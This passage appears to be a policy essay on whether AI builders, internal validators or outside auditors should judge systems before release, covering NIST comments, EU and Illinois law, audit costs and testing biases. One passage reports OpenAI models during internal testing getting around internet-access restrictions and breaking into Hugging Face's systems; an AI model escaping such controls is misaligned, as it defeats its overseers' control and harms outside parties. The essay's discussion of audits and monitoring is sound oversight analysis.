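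*Test Better* (2013) describes a team at GitHub that had no tester and made everyone responsible for testing. Its author calls the common belief that developers should not test their own code "hogwash". But he also says the team became much better at testing with the help of Drew, a colleague who seems to have been a tester himself, so the team had the expertise without the job title. TechBeacon's *The future of software testing* similarly says that some companies are losing the role of tester while the work remains.

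Some companies may have lost the expertise too. DevelopSense describes an organisation that dismissed its testers and then had to train its developers in deeper testing, which takes considerable knowledge of the field where people will use the software. *The Amnesia Cycle and Why AI Is Turning Developers Back Into Testers* accepts that much of the move to developer testing was good, but argues that it removed a useful difference in incentives. Developers wanted to ship the product, while testers were rewarded for finding conditions that made it fail.

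These accounts are testimony, some of it second-hand, and none compares similar teams with and without a test department. They therefore cannot show which arrangement produces fewer faults, but they suggest that a firm making consumer software can survive without separate testers.

### What industry told NIST in 2025

In September 2025, three industry bodies replied to NIST's request for comments on its outline for a TEVV standard. None of the three argued directly that builders should check their own systems.

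The Frontier Model Forum came closest to addressing the question. It referred NIST to its report on third-party assessment, which describes three kinds of work for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, test the model by their own methods, or lend the developer expertise it lacks. The developer chooses when to bring outsiders in and how deeply they look. The Forum also allows internal assessors to run tests by their own methods, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that made the original assessment. This is close to the separate internal team that NIST recommends.

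It also asked NIST to distinguish the testing that goes on while a company develops and deploys a system from conformity assessment, which determines whether a system meets a standard. The two use similar methods for different purposes. The case for leaving checking to the builders is much stronger for testing during development and deployment than for conformity assessment.

TechNet and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) both told NIST they wanted more adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and monitoring that continues after release. Both also asked for guidance on "purple teaming", in which the people attacking a system work with the people defending it. Neither asked NIST to say who should judge the results, but TechNet suggested that NIST refer practitioners to SR 11-7, which was then still in force and called for independent challenge.

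Civil society groups were more direct. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, asked NIST in its *Comments on Proposed Zero Draft Outline for a Standard on AI* (2025) to promote independent reviews and audits of TEVV results. It warned that without ways to hold companies accountable, the process would become "simply a checkbox exercise". Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, took a position somewhere in between. In *HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), it asked NIST to emphasise diverse evaluation teams and reporting by the wider community. In August 2026 NIST still listed the draft only as an outline, so it is not yet clear whose advice it will follow.

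### Who makes the final judgement

Most arguments for leaving checking to the builders concern faults that someone can find and repair during development. They are good reasons for the bank's data scientists to run hundreds of tests before a validator arrives, but they don't show that the same people should decide whether one year of repayments is enough evidence to release a model for five-year loans.

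A case for letting builders make that decision too would have to rest on how easily they can reverse it. Slashdot reports that The Iconic put every new feature behind a switch so that developers could turn it off without installing new code. If a change to a shop's website goes wrong, customers complain or stop buying, and a developer can turn the feature off. A week-long review by a validator might cost the company more than the fault would.

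The loan model's mistaken approvals, by contrast, take months or years to appear as defaults, and its mistaken refusals never appear. Turning the model off would not get loans to the people it wrongly refused.

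## The case for outside auditors before release

Suppose a small bank buys its loan model from a software vendor, and the vendor says that validators in a separate department examined and approved the model. A vendor with careless validators would say the same thing, so the bank can't easily tell whether these validators were careful. An outside auditor could help the bank decide whether to trust their approval.

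Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a detailed case for such audits of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones. They want outsiders with access to non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims, and to assess developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Several co-authors work at organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if audits became normal. The paper relies heavily on experience in other industries because the kind of audit it proposes barely exists in AI.

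### Why an internal check may not be enough

Brundage and colleagues think self-assessment falls short partly because a developer's staff cannot easily foresee every way their system might harm people outside the company. A close team is also prone to groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings together. An outside auditor has taken no part in the team's discussions and may bring knowledge the team lacks. For example, an auditor who has examined ten lenders' models might have found that four were trained on data that left out every applicant the lender had refused. That auditor would ask our vendor about this on the first day.

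The other reason is incentives, because a frontier developer has to decide when its own system is too risky to release while competing with other companies to release systems. Brundage and colleagues say this can lead managers to press safety staff to narrow a review or approve a system early.

A separate internal team might deal with much of this, but Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. A chief executive who has worked with an internal team for years may have good reason to trust it, but a customer or an insurer has no such experience and knows who pays the team's salaries. For them, being able to believe an outside auditor's result matters as much as the auditor finding more faults.

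The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reached a similar view in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). NTIA says internal evaluations are more mature than independent ones and often the starting point for them, but are unlikely to be sufficient because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It also accepts that companies may examine themselves less rigorously if they have to open the results to outsiders. This is an argument for having both kinds of review, because if an auditor's report reassures the public, the internal team can write frankly for its own managers.

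Audits might also change which companies succeed. A careful developer spends more on safety, but without audits a careless one can make the same claims while spending less. Customers who can't tell the difference have no reason to pay the careful developer more. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits would let customers see the difference, and that developers expecting an audit would put better safeguards in place earlier.

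### Evidence that companies cannot publish

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have legitimate reasons to keep much of their evidence secret rather than publish it for everyone to judge. A full account of how a model's safeguards against biological weapons failed in testing would help anyone who wanted to defeat them. The vendor of a loan model could not publish the income records it used for training, and explaining exactly how the model detects false applications would help fraudsters.

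They expect confidential information to become more important. Companies may use their most dangerous models only internally, or give selected customers versions with fewer restrictions, so people who test the public product will learn little about those models. As systems become more complicated, their final answers will also reveal less about how the systems reached them.

An auditor can read the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion about it. The auditor needs expertise as well as access, because test results don't show which tests are missing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices when the material is sensitive. The company could correct factual errors in a draft report but could not change the conclusion. If it refused access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial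 auditors do.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A developer may have a dozen versions of a model, including some with fewer safeguards for particular customers and some that its own staff use with wide permissions. A favourable report on the best-known version could be accurate and still mislead people about the company. In our example, an auditor might approve the vendor's standard loan model while the bank buys a customised version that nobody outside the vendor has checked.

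Government inspectors could do this work, and some already test advanced models. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to match the industry's pace. They also worry about giving any single institution too much power over AI. Under their plan, governments would set the rules for auditors and punish negligent ones.

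### Why the judgement belongs at the final gate

Brundage and colleagues want auditing to continue throughout a system's life, so one audit before release would not be enough for them. There are still good reasons to require auditors to reach a conclusion before the system is released.

Just before release, the builders have stopped making changes, so an outside auditor's conclusion applies to the version that customers will receive. The evidence is also complete, so the auditor can see whether anyone dealt with a warning from months before and whether a test in the original plan ever took place. Like any other checker, the auditor should start well before release but wait for the final version before reaching a conclusion.

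By refusing to approve a system before release, an auditor can also prevent harm that nobody could undo later, such as the loan model wrongly turning down applicants. Developers may not be able to withdraw a general-purpose model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can keep a copy.

For the most capable models, even a check just before release can be too late. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI models, during internal testing in 2026, got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An audit at release would not have prevented this. If a model could do serious damage inside the company that built it, an auditor would have to examine it before the company's staff started using it widely.

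### When an audit is worth its cost

Audits cost money and delay releases, so it makes little sense to audit every system. A simple calculation helps to show which systems justify one. An audit pays if

p × q × f × L > fee + cost of delay.

Here p is the chance that a serious fault remains after the builders and any internal team have finished checking, and q is the chance that the auditor finds it. L is the loss the fault would cause, and f is the share of L that finding the fault before release would prevent.

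Suppose p is 2 per cent, q is 40 per cent and f is 80 per cent. Their product is 0.64 per cent. If a fault in a large lender's model would cause a loss of $500 million, the expected benefit of the audit is $3.2 million. If the same fault at a small lender would cost $5 million, the expected benefit is $32,000.

Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a basic audit of a frontier system, lasting a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit of a loan model might cost less, but at those prices the large lender should buy one and the small lender should not. If delay cost nothing, an audit would break even when the potential loss was about $47 million at the lower fee and $94 million at the higher one.

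These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true values of p and q for a new AI system. But changing them shows what the result depends on.

| Case | p | q | f | L | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lender | 2% | 40% | 80% | $500 million | $3.2 million |
| Small lender | 2% | 40% | 80% | $5 million | $32,000 |
| Large lender with a very good internal team | 0.5% | 40% | 80% | $500 million | $800,000 |
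| Large lender with a superficial auditor | 2% | 5% | 80% | $500 million | $400,000 |

A very good internal team leaves fewer faults for the auditor to find, which reduces the benefit of the audit by three-quarters. A superficial auditor might not be worth the fee even at a large lender. The share f depends on whether anyone acts on the findings, and it could be close to zero if the company can release the system whatever the auditor says.

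Delay may cost more than the audit fee. Suppose waiting three weeks for an audit costs a frontier developer $30 million. With the original values of p, q and f, the audit would pay for itself only if the loss exceeded about $4.8 billion. This is another reason for auditors to start early, so that only their last checks delay the release.

The calculation includes everyone's losses, but the builder usually bears only some of them. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the vendor of the loan model a tenth of the $500 million, the audit is worth $320,000 to the vendor and $3.2 million to everyone together. The vendor might reasonably decline to pay for it. Companies acting in their own interest may therefore commission too few audits, and a legal requirement could be justified where the possible harm to others is large.

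In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) also want outside checks to depend on risk, including how severe and reversible the harm would be. They add that risk depends on how people use a model. An employer might use one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an outside evaluator. For less risky uses, they think the developer's own tests can be enough.

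### European law

European lawmakers require outside auditors for only some high-risk systems. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers the conformity assessment that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring of individuals, the builder carries out this assessment itself. The builder of our loan model would therefore check its own quality management and technical documents and declare that the model complied, with no outside review required.

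The main exception on the list is biometrics, which includes systems that identify people by their faces. Builders of these systems can assess themselves if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess such systems. AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, goes through the product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body too. If a builder substantially modifies a high-risk system, it must repeat the assessment.

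The European Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

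General-purpose models come under separate rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. This part of the code applies only to models that could pose very large-scale risks. A company that has signed can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators early and found none.

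Under the code, outsiders run tests, and the company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. NIST's idea of separating testers from validators would also allow this arrangement, which leaves the final judgement with the company, the party with the most to gain from a release.

### Illinois and other American laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but neither requires an audit, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

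Illinois's frontier AI safety law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its heavier duties, including the audit, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the audits do not start until 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, requires the developer to hire a third-party auditor each year that has experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's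 premises. The auditor reports any material failure to comply and assesses the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor signs the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The Illinois law includes most of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues want, but not a final check before release. The audit is annual and is not tied to any particular release, so a developer could release a model in February and have its audit in November. The auditor also cannot stop a release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A $1 million penalty is not much of a deterrent to a company with revenue in the billions, though a published report of a serious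 failure might be.

Kalkar and colleagues survey the other American measures. Most concern independent verification organisations, expert bodies that a government would license or designate to assess AI systems.

| Measure | Status | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Self-assessment for most listed uses; notified bodies for some biometric systems and many regulated products |
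| EU code of practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary | Outside testing of general-purpose models that pose the largest risks, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026; audits start in January 2028 | Annual outside audit of large frontier developers |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designation of verification organisations; no company has to use one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Pilot programme with up to five verification organisations |
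| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Study of whether such organisations would be feasible and useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Voluntary licences for verification organisations |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed organisations would assess frontier models for catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Outside assessment of large frontier developers every six months |

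Most of the enacted American measures create or study a supply of evaluators but do not require anyone to hire them. Kalkar and colleagues also complain that current designs focus on frontier models and catastrophic risks and neglect everyday uses of AI. The EU, for example, classes the loan model as high-risk but lets its builder assess it, and the Illinois law does not cover it.

### Amodei's proposals

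Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a much stronger system than the one in Illinois. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed letting governments block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The two plans differ in that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

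More recently, Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that legislation should rest on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of the most advanced development. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article about the essay, government agencies or third parties they license would test frontier models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. The government could then block a model's release or even its training. Amodei wants a defined procedure for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

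Developers would also have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, which would address cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. A company could still be sued if its model passed the tests. Amodei would let states add stricter rules to a federal law in most areas.

Under this plan, a public authority would make the final decision on release, based on evidence from auditors and agencies. That would address the weakness in the Illinois law. It would also give officials great power over an industry they may not understand well, which is presumably why Amodei wants a defined procedure.

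Some readers may find the proposals more credible because companies rarely ask for laws that let the government stop their products. But David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models businesses use.

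### The cost to small firms

Sacks is right that the cost of an audit does not fall in proportion to a company's size. A $500,000 fee is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with sales of $500 million, but 10 per cent for one with sales of $5 million. Small firms would also find it harder to survive a delay. If every AI product needed an outside audit, some would never reach the market, and large companies would have fewer competitors.

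But a law can exempt small firms, as the Illinois law does with its revenue threshold, and Amodei's testing proposal likewise concerns frontier models. Neither seems aimed at a company that adapts someone else's model to sort its invoices. Brundage and colleagues also argue that audits of the largest developers help the firms that build on those developers' models. A start-up cannot afford to investigate the model behind its product, but it could rely on a published audit that the model's developer paid for.

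The exemption has its own drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. A published audit of a large model also leaves open questions about how a small firm uses that model. Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding about one version and use should not automatically apply to another. If a start-up turned an audited general-purpose model into a loan-screening product, the developer's auditor would probably not have assessed whether the product treated seasonal workers fairly.

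It would make more sense to base the requirement partly on the possible loss. By the earlier calculation, a small firm whose system could cause $500 million of harm is a good candidate for an audit, even if it could not easily pay. A government or a large customer, for example, might then have to help with the fee.

Large developers could also capture the audit system without affecting small firms, by writing the standards for their own audits. Kalkar and colleagues warn that mandates without well-designed institutions leave oversight open to capture. Brundage and colleagues would put people from outside both the AI industry and the auditing industry on the board of the body that supervises auditors. That seems to address this kind of capture better than an exemption would.

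### The shortage of auditors

An auditor of frontier AI may need to understand machine learning, computer security, company governance and sometimes virology. Few people know even two of these well, and many AI experts hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit but allow other team members to own them if they disclose it, because a complete ban might leave too few qualified people.

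A law that demanded more audits than competent auditors could carry out would encourage superficial audits. It might do more harm than having no law, because customers would trust the reports. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators already face very short deadlines and limited access to information. The Institute for Security and Technology says that most of what OpenAI's plan would need to work has yet to be built, including the institutions that would do the assessing.

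Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to increase the supply of auditors. Specialist organisations could work together on an audit, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole. Many university researchers have the right technical skills and could do audits part-time after extra training. With an accreditation programme, companies would know whom to hire and people would have a reason to learn the work. Anthropic's framework adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough money and access.

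Legal risk could also keep auditors away. Brundage and colleagues point out that most auditors have far less money than the companies they would examine. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue, so an auditor might reasonably refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, where audits are needed most. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but they want it to be narrow because an auditor who could never be held responsible would have less reason to be careful.

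The supply of auditors is unlikely to grow much before there is demand for them, because few firms will train people for audits that nobody has to buy. Illinois allows almost eighteen months between the signing of its law and the first audits, and its thresholds limit the requirement to a small number of companies, which seems a reasonable way to start. The shortage of auditors is a strong argument against requiring audits of every high-risk system next year, but a weaker one against requiring them of a few very large developers in 2028.

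The states' timetables do not align very well. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a separate California measure requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, a year after the Illinois audits begin.

### Box-ticking

Even a competent auditor can end up working through a checklist. If a standard for loan models requires auditors to submit forms with a blank income box, vendors will soon make sure their models handle blank boxes correctly, but may do nothing about income entered in the wrong currency. Brundage and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, that people who have to meet a target tend to pursue it instead of what it was meant to measure. The problem is worse in AI because official standards can take years to revise, while the systems change within months.

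One proposal is to fix the aims of an audit but leave the methods to the auditor, who should be free to choose the tests and investigate anything unexpected. Companies should agree not to keep the auditor's test questions or train models on them. To catch companies that break this agreement, the auditor could include distinctive marker text among the questions and later check whether a new model has learned it.

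If auditors have discretion, a company could look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a supervisory body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The new body could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and see whether the conclusions matched, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

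However, one commenter told NTIA that if the law made auditors liable for false assurances, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Such questions are safer for the auditor because they leave less to dispute, but it is easier to dispute whether a year of repayments is enough evidence to release a model for five-year loans.

A more basic problem with the Illinois law is that each developer decides how much risk its own safety framework allows. Auditors will check whether the developer has done what the law requires, and much of that is writing the framework, publishing it and following it. A company that promised very little could therefore pass every year, while one that made demanding promises and missed a few could receive a critical report. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards for auditors to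 apply. They mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how developers can stay below it, but they do not endorse a particular scheme.

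## Do builders' tests miss the builders' own mistakes?

An honest builder with plenty of time can still write a test that a faulty system passes. The data scientists at our bank might test the loan model mostly on applications they expect it to handle well. They might misunderstand what the bank wanted and build that misunderstanding into both the model and the test. Facts about the test cases might reach the model during training. Or the data scientists might try many versions of the model and report the best score, which would be partly due to luck.

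Since 1960, psychologists have studied how people choose test cases, and the effect of luck is easy to calculate. Misunderstandings and leaks are harder to study, because builders usually don't know they have made these mistakes.

### Choosing cases that ought to pass

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal, he told them whether it fitted. A typical person guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" and proposes 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, so the person announces the guess, but it is wrong because Wason's rule was any three numbers in ascending order. To discover the mistake, the person needed to propose a set that the guess ruled out, such as 1, 2, 3, which also fits.

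The psychologists Klayman and Ha called this habit a positive test strategy. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation of rule-based machine learning models* (2018) explains that people who use it examine cases they expect to confirm an idea, instead of those most likely to disprove it. The strategy differs slightly from confirmation bias, which concerns ideas that people already hold firmly.

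Testing only sets that fit the guess can reveal that the guess is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers below 50 that go up by two", somebody who tried 100, 102, 104 would have learned at once that the guess was too broad. In the real task the guess was too narrow, so every set that fitted it also fitted the rule, and no number of such trials could reveal the mistake.

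Builders can miss their own mistakes in the same way. If the data scientists test the loan model only on complete applications with ordinary incomes, they may well find faults in how it treats those applications. But they could run any number of such tests without learning that the software fills in an average when the income box is blank.

Builders may also check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes this as a common form of confirmation bias in experimental computing. Suppose the loan model's first test gives a default rate of 3.9 per cent. The data scientists look for an error, find that they matched 200 borrowers to the wrong repayment records, and correct the figure to 3.1 per cent. If the first result had been 2.7 per cent, they might not have looked for an error. Even if every correction they made was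 right, the reported figures would still be too favourable on average, because they would miss more of the errors that make the model look better.

### Experiments with software testers

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments on positive test strategy in a more practical setting than Wason's. People with different levels of expertise tested software against its specification, and they tended to test only the functions the specification described. Greater expertise and a more complete specification reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

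In a 1993 summary of their early work, *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues report that testers ran about four times as many tests meant to show that a program works as tests that challenged it. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and then tested mainly against it. For *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994), Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman asked people to think aloud while testing. They concluded that the specification largely determines what testers think of checking.

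Salman (2019), in *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing*, reports a more recent experiment with 42 students, whom the researchers treated as novice professionals. The students designed tests for a music player that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. The researchers listed 18 possible tests of behaviour that the specification described and 50 of behaviour that it left open, such as whether the player can connect to the website that supplies its data. They measured each student's bias as

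z = c/18 − i/50,

where c is the number of tests the student wrote from the list of 18 and i is the number from the list of 50. A student who wrote nine of the 18 and five of the 50 would have a z of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and an unbiased student would have a z of zero. All 42 students were above zero, even though their lecturers had specifically encouraged them to think of cases outside the specification. The difference between the two kinds of test had an effect size of about 0.6 on a scale where researchers usually call 0.5 large.

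This result warrants caution because more than 80 per cent of the students had less than six months' experience of testing, and they designed tests without running them, so they never had the satisfaction of finding a fault. It is also sensible to check the described functions first. But half of the students had an hour, twice as long as the others, and six of those 21 stopped early, apparently because they had run out of ideas.

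The result has held up in later experiments. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined the original experiment with three replications, two by outside groups, and again found a significant bias. Time pressure increased the bias in the combined results but not in the original experiment.

These studies measure which tests people write, but a bank cares about which faults those tests miss. *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD* (Causevic, Shukla and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to measuring this. It reports an experiment at Infosys, an Indian software company, in which volunteer employees wrote both code and tests and were randomly assigned to different ways of working. Negative tests, roughly those that used the program in ways its requirements did not cover, made up 29 per cent of the tests but revealed 71 per cent of the defects that anyone's tests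 found. An average negative test therefore revealed about six times as many defects as an average positive one.

Programmers who wrote only negative tests would not necessarily find six times as many faults, because a programmer who runs positive tests while writing a program may already have repaired most of the faults that such tests can reveal. One of the Infosys groups had instructions to use negative testing, so 29 per cent may be higher than programmers would manage by themselves. Still, programmers who write so few of the more productive tests are probably missing faults. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, also links confirmation bias in testing to more defects in finished products.

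Professionals describe a similar pattern in their own work. Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm, in *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, asked 60 practitioners what share of their tests were negative. Twelve put it below 5 per cent, 23 put it between 5 and 25 per cent, 17 put it higher, and eight did not know. 87 per cent agreed that preconceptions were a concern in testing, but only 70 per cent agreed that preconceptions affected their own judgements. Builders who know about the bias may therefore still see it mainly in their colleagues.

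Asking an AI model to write the tests may not help. Salman, Waseem and colleagues give preliminary evidence in *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* that ChatGPT-4.0 shows the same bias when it designs tests. That model is now old, so this is only weak evidence about the models builders use today.

This evidence supports the claim that builders' tests have gaps, but it gives much less support to the claim that other people's tests would not. Salman's students had not built the music player, and they were biased too. The experiments varied the testers' expertise, the specification, the time available and the method of work, but they did not compare builders with people who tested the same program without having built it. A separate tester working from the same specification might leave out the same cases.

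### One misreading in both the system and the test

Suppose the bank's specification requires the software to decline anyone who has missed more than two payments "in the past year". The lending division means the last twelve months. The data scientist who writes this part of the software takes it to mean the previous calendar year, and writes a test to match. In the test, someone who has missed three payments since January applies in June. The software lets the application through, as the data scientist expects, so the test passes.

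More tests of this kind would not help, because the data scientist would work out every expected answer from the same misreading. The test could also make the fault harder to remove, because if a colleague later corrected the software, the old test would fail and the colleague might conclude that the correction was wrong.

Salman's experiment gives a small example of how this happens. The researchers threw out 14 of the 385 tests that the students designed, some because they were duplicates and others because the student had misunderstood the specification. One student, for example, expected the player to fetch its data by the user's location, but it was supposed to use the artist who was playing. The researchers noticed the mistake because they knew what the specification meant. If the student had also written the player, it would probably have used the location too, and the test would have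 passed.

A careful builder working alone could find signs of the other ways of missing a fault, for example by listing the inputs that no test covers or counting how many versions the team tried. A misreading leaves no such sign, because the builder's code, test and expectations all agree. The argument for involving a second person is very strong here, though that person has to know what the bank wanted and not just read the same ambiguous sentence.

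### Test data that reaches the model

A test on old cases is useful only if the model has not already learned from them. The bank's data scientists kept 20,000 applications out of the training data for this reason. But some people apply for several loans. If the data scientists divided the applications at random, one person's 2021 application might be in the training data and the same person's 2023 application in the test data. The model could then do well on the 2023 application partly because it had learned how that person repaid the 2021 loan.

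Suppose the model predicts correctly for 80 per cent of new applicants and for 98 per cent of people it has met in training. If a fifth of the test applications come from people it has met, its measured accuracy will be

0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 98 = 83.6 per cent.

The extra 3.6 points will disappear when the bank uses the model on strangers. The data scientists followed the usual rule that no application may appear in both sets, so a quick check for duplicates would find none.

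Information can also leak through the builders' own decisions. *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* describes how researchers in computer systems commonly develop and evaluate a system on the same benchmarks, or standard tests, because they have only a few. They often set the system's thresholds at a "sweet spot" found on those benchmarks. Our data scientists would do the same if they tried every cut-off from 5 to 12 per cent on the 20,000 applications, chose 8 per cent because it gave the best result, and then reported that result. The test would then have influenced the system's design, even though no test application had entered the training data.

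This problem is harder for builders of large language models. They train their models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers. They can search the training text for exact copies of the questions, but translations and paraphrases are much harder to find.

### The best of ten versions

Builders rarely make just one version of a model. Suppose a team makes ten, all of which would answer exactly 80 per cent of questions correctly if it could ask them infinitely many. The team tests each version on 1,000 questions. Because the questions are only a sample, the scores will vary around 80 per cent with a standard error of

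√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points.

Suppose a team tests ten versions of a system on 1,000 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80 per cent. One might score 78.9 per cent and another 81.2 per cent by luck alone. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors, or 1.9 points, above the true value. The team releases the highest-scoring version and reports its score, which is on average 81.9 per cent. The team ran the test correctly, but the version it released is no better than the other nine, and its expected score on 1,000 new questions is 80 per cent.

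The overstatement grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of questions.

| Versions tested | Average overstatement with 1,000 questions | With 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 27 | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |

These figures are upper estimates for most real teams, because versions of one model tend to fail on many of the same questions. If the correlation between their scores were 0.75, the overstatement for ten versions would halve to about one point.

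The versions may also differ in quality, in which case picking the winner makes sense. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the same as the luck. The winner of ten would then beat the average score by about 2.8 points, half of which would be real. The team should release that version but not advertise the whole 2.8 points.

Even two points matter when a system has to meet a limit, such as the bank's maximum default rate of 3 per cent. Suppose the data scientists make ten versions of the loan model, each with a true rate of 3.1 per cent. If each version approves 12,000 of the old applications, the standard error is about 0.16 points, and any one version has roughly a 26 per cent chance of scoring below 3 per cent. If the versions' errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 95 per cent. The chance would be lower if the versions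 approved mostly the same people, but the bank could still easily release a model whose true rate is above the limit.

### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. An outside group runs it, so builders do not grade their own models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could still test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has an interest in the rules because its own models are on the leaderboard.

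To separate luck from quality, the researchers also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names in March 2025. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069. Four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them, and each could have lost a place to the higher-scoring copy. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained those 17 points without improving its model.

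When Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because the two versions had different strengths. They also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent, with ten versions gaining about 100 points in one place and twenty gaining about 50 in another. The experiment with identical copies therefore supports the existence of the effect better than the simulations support any estimate of its size for Meta.

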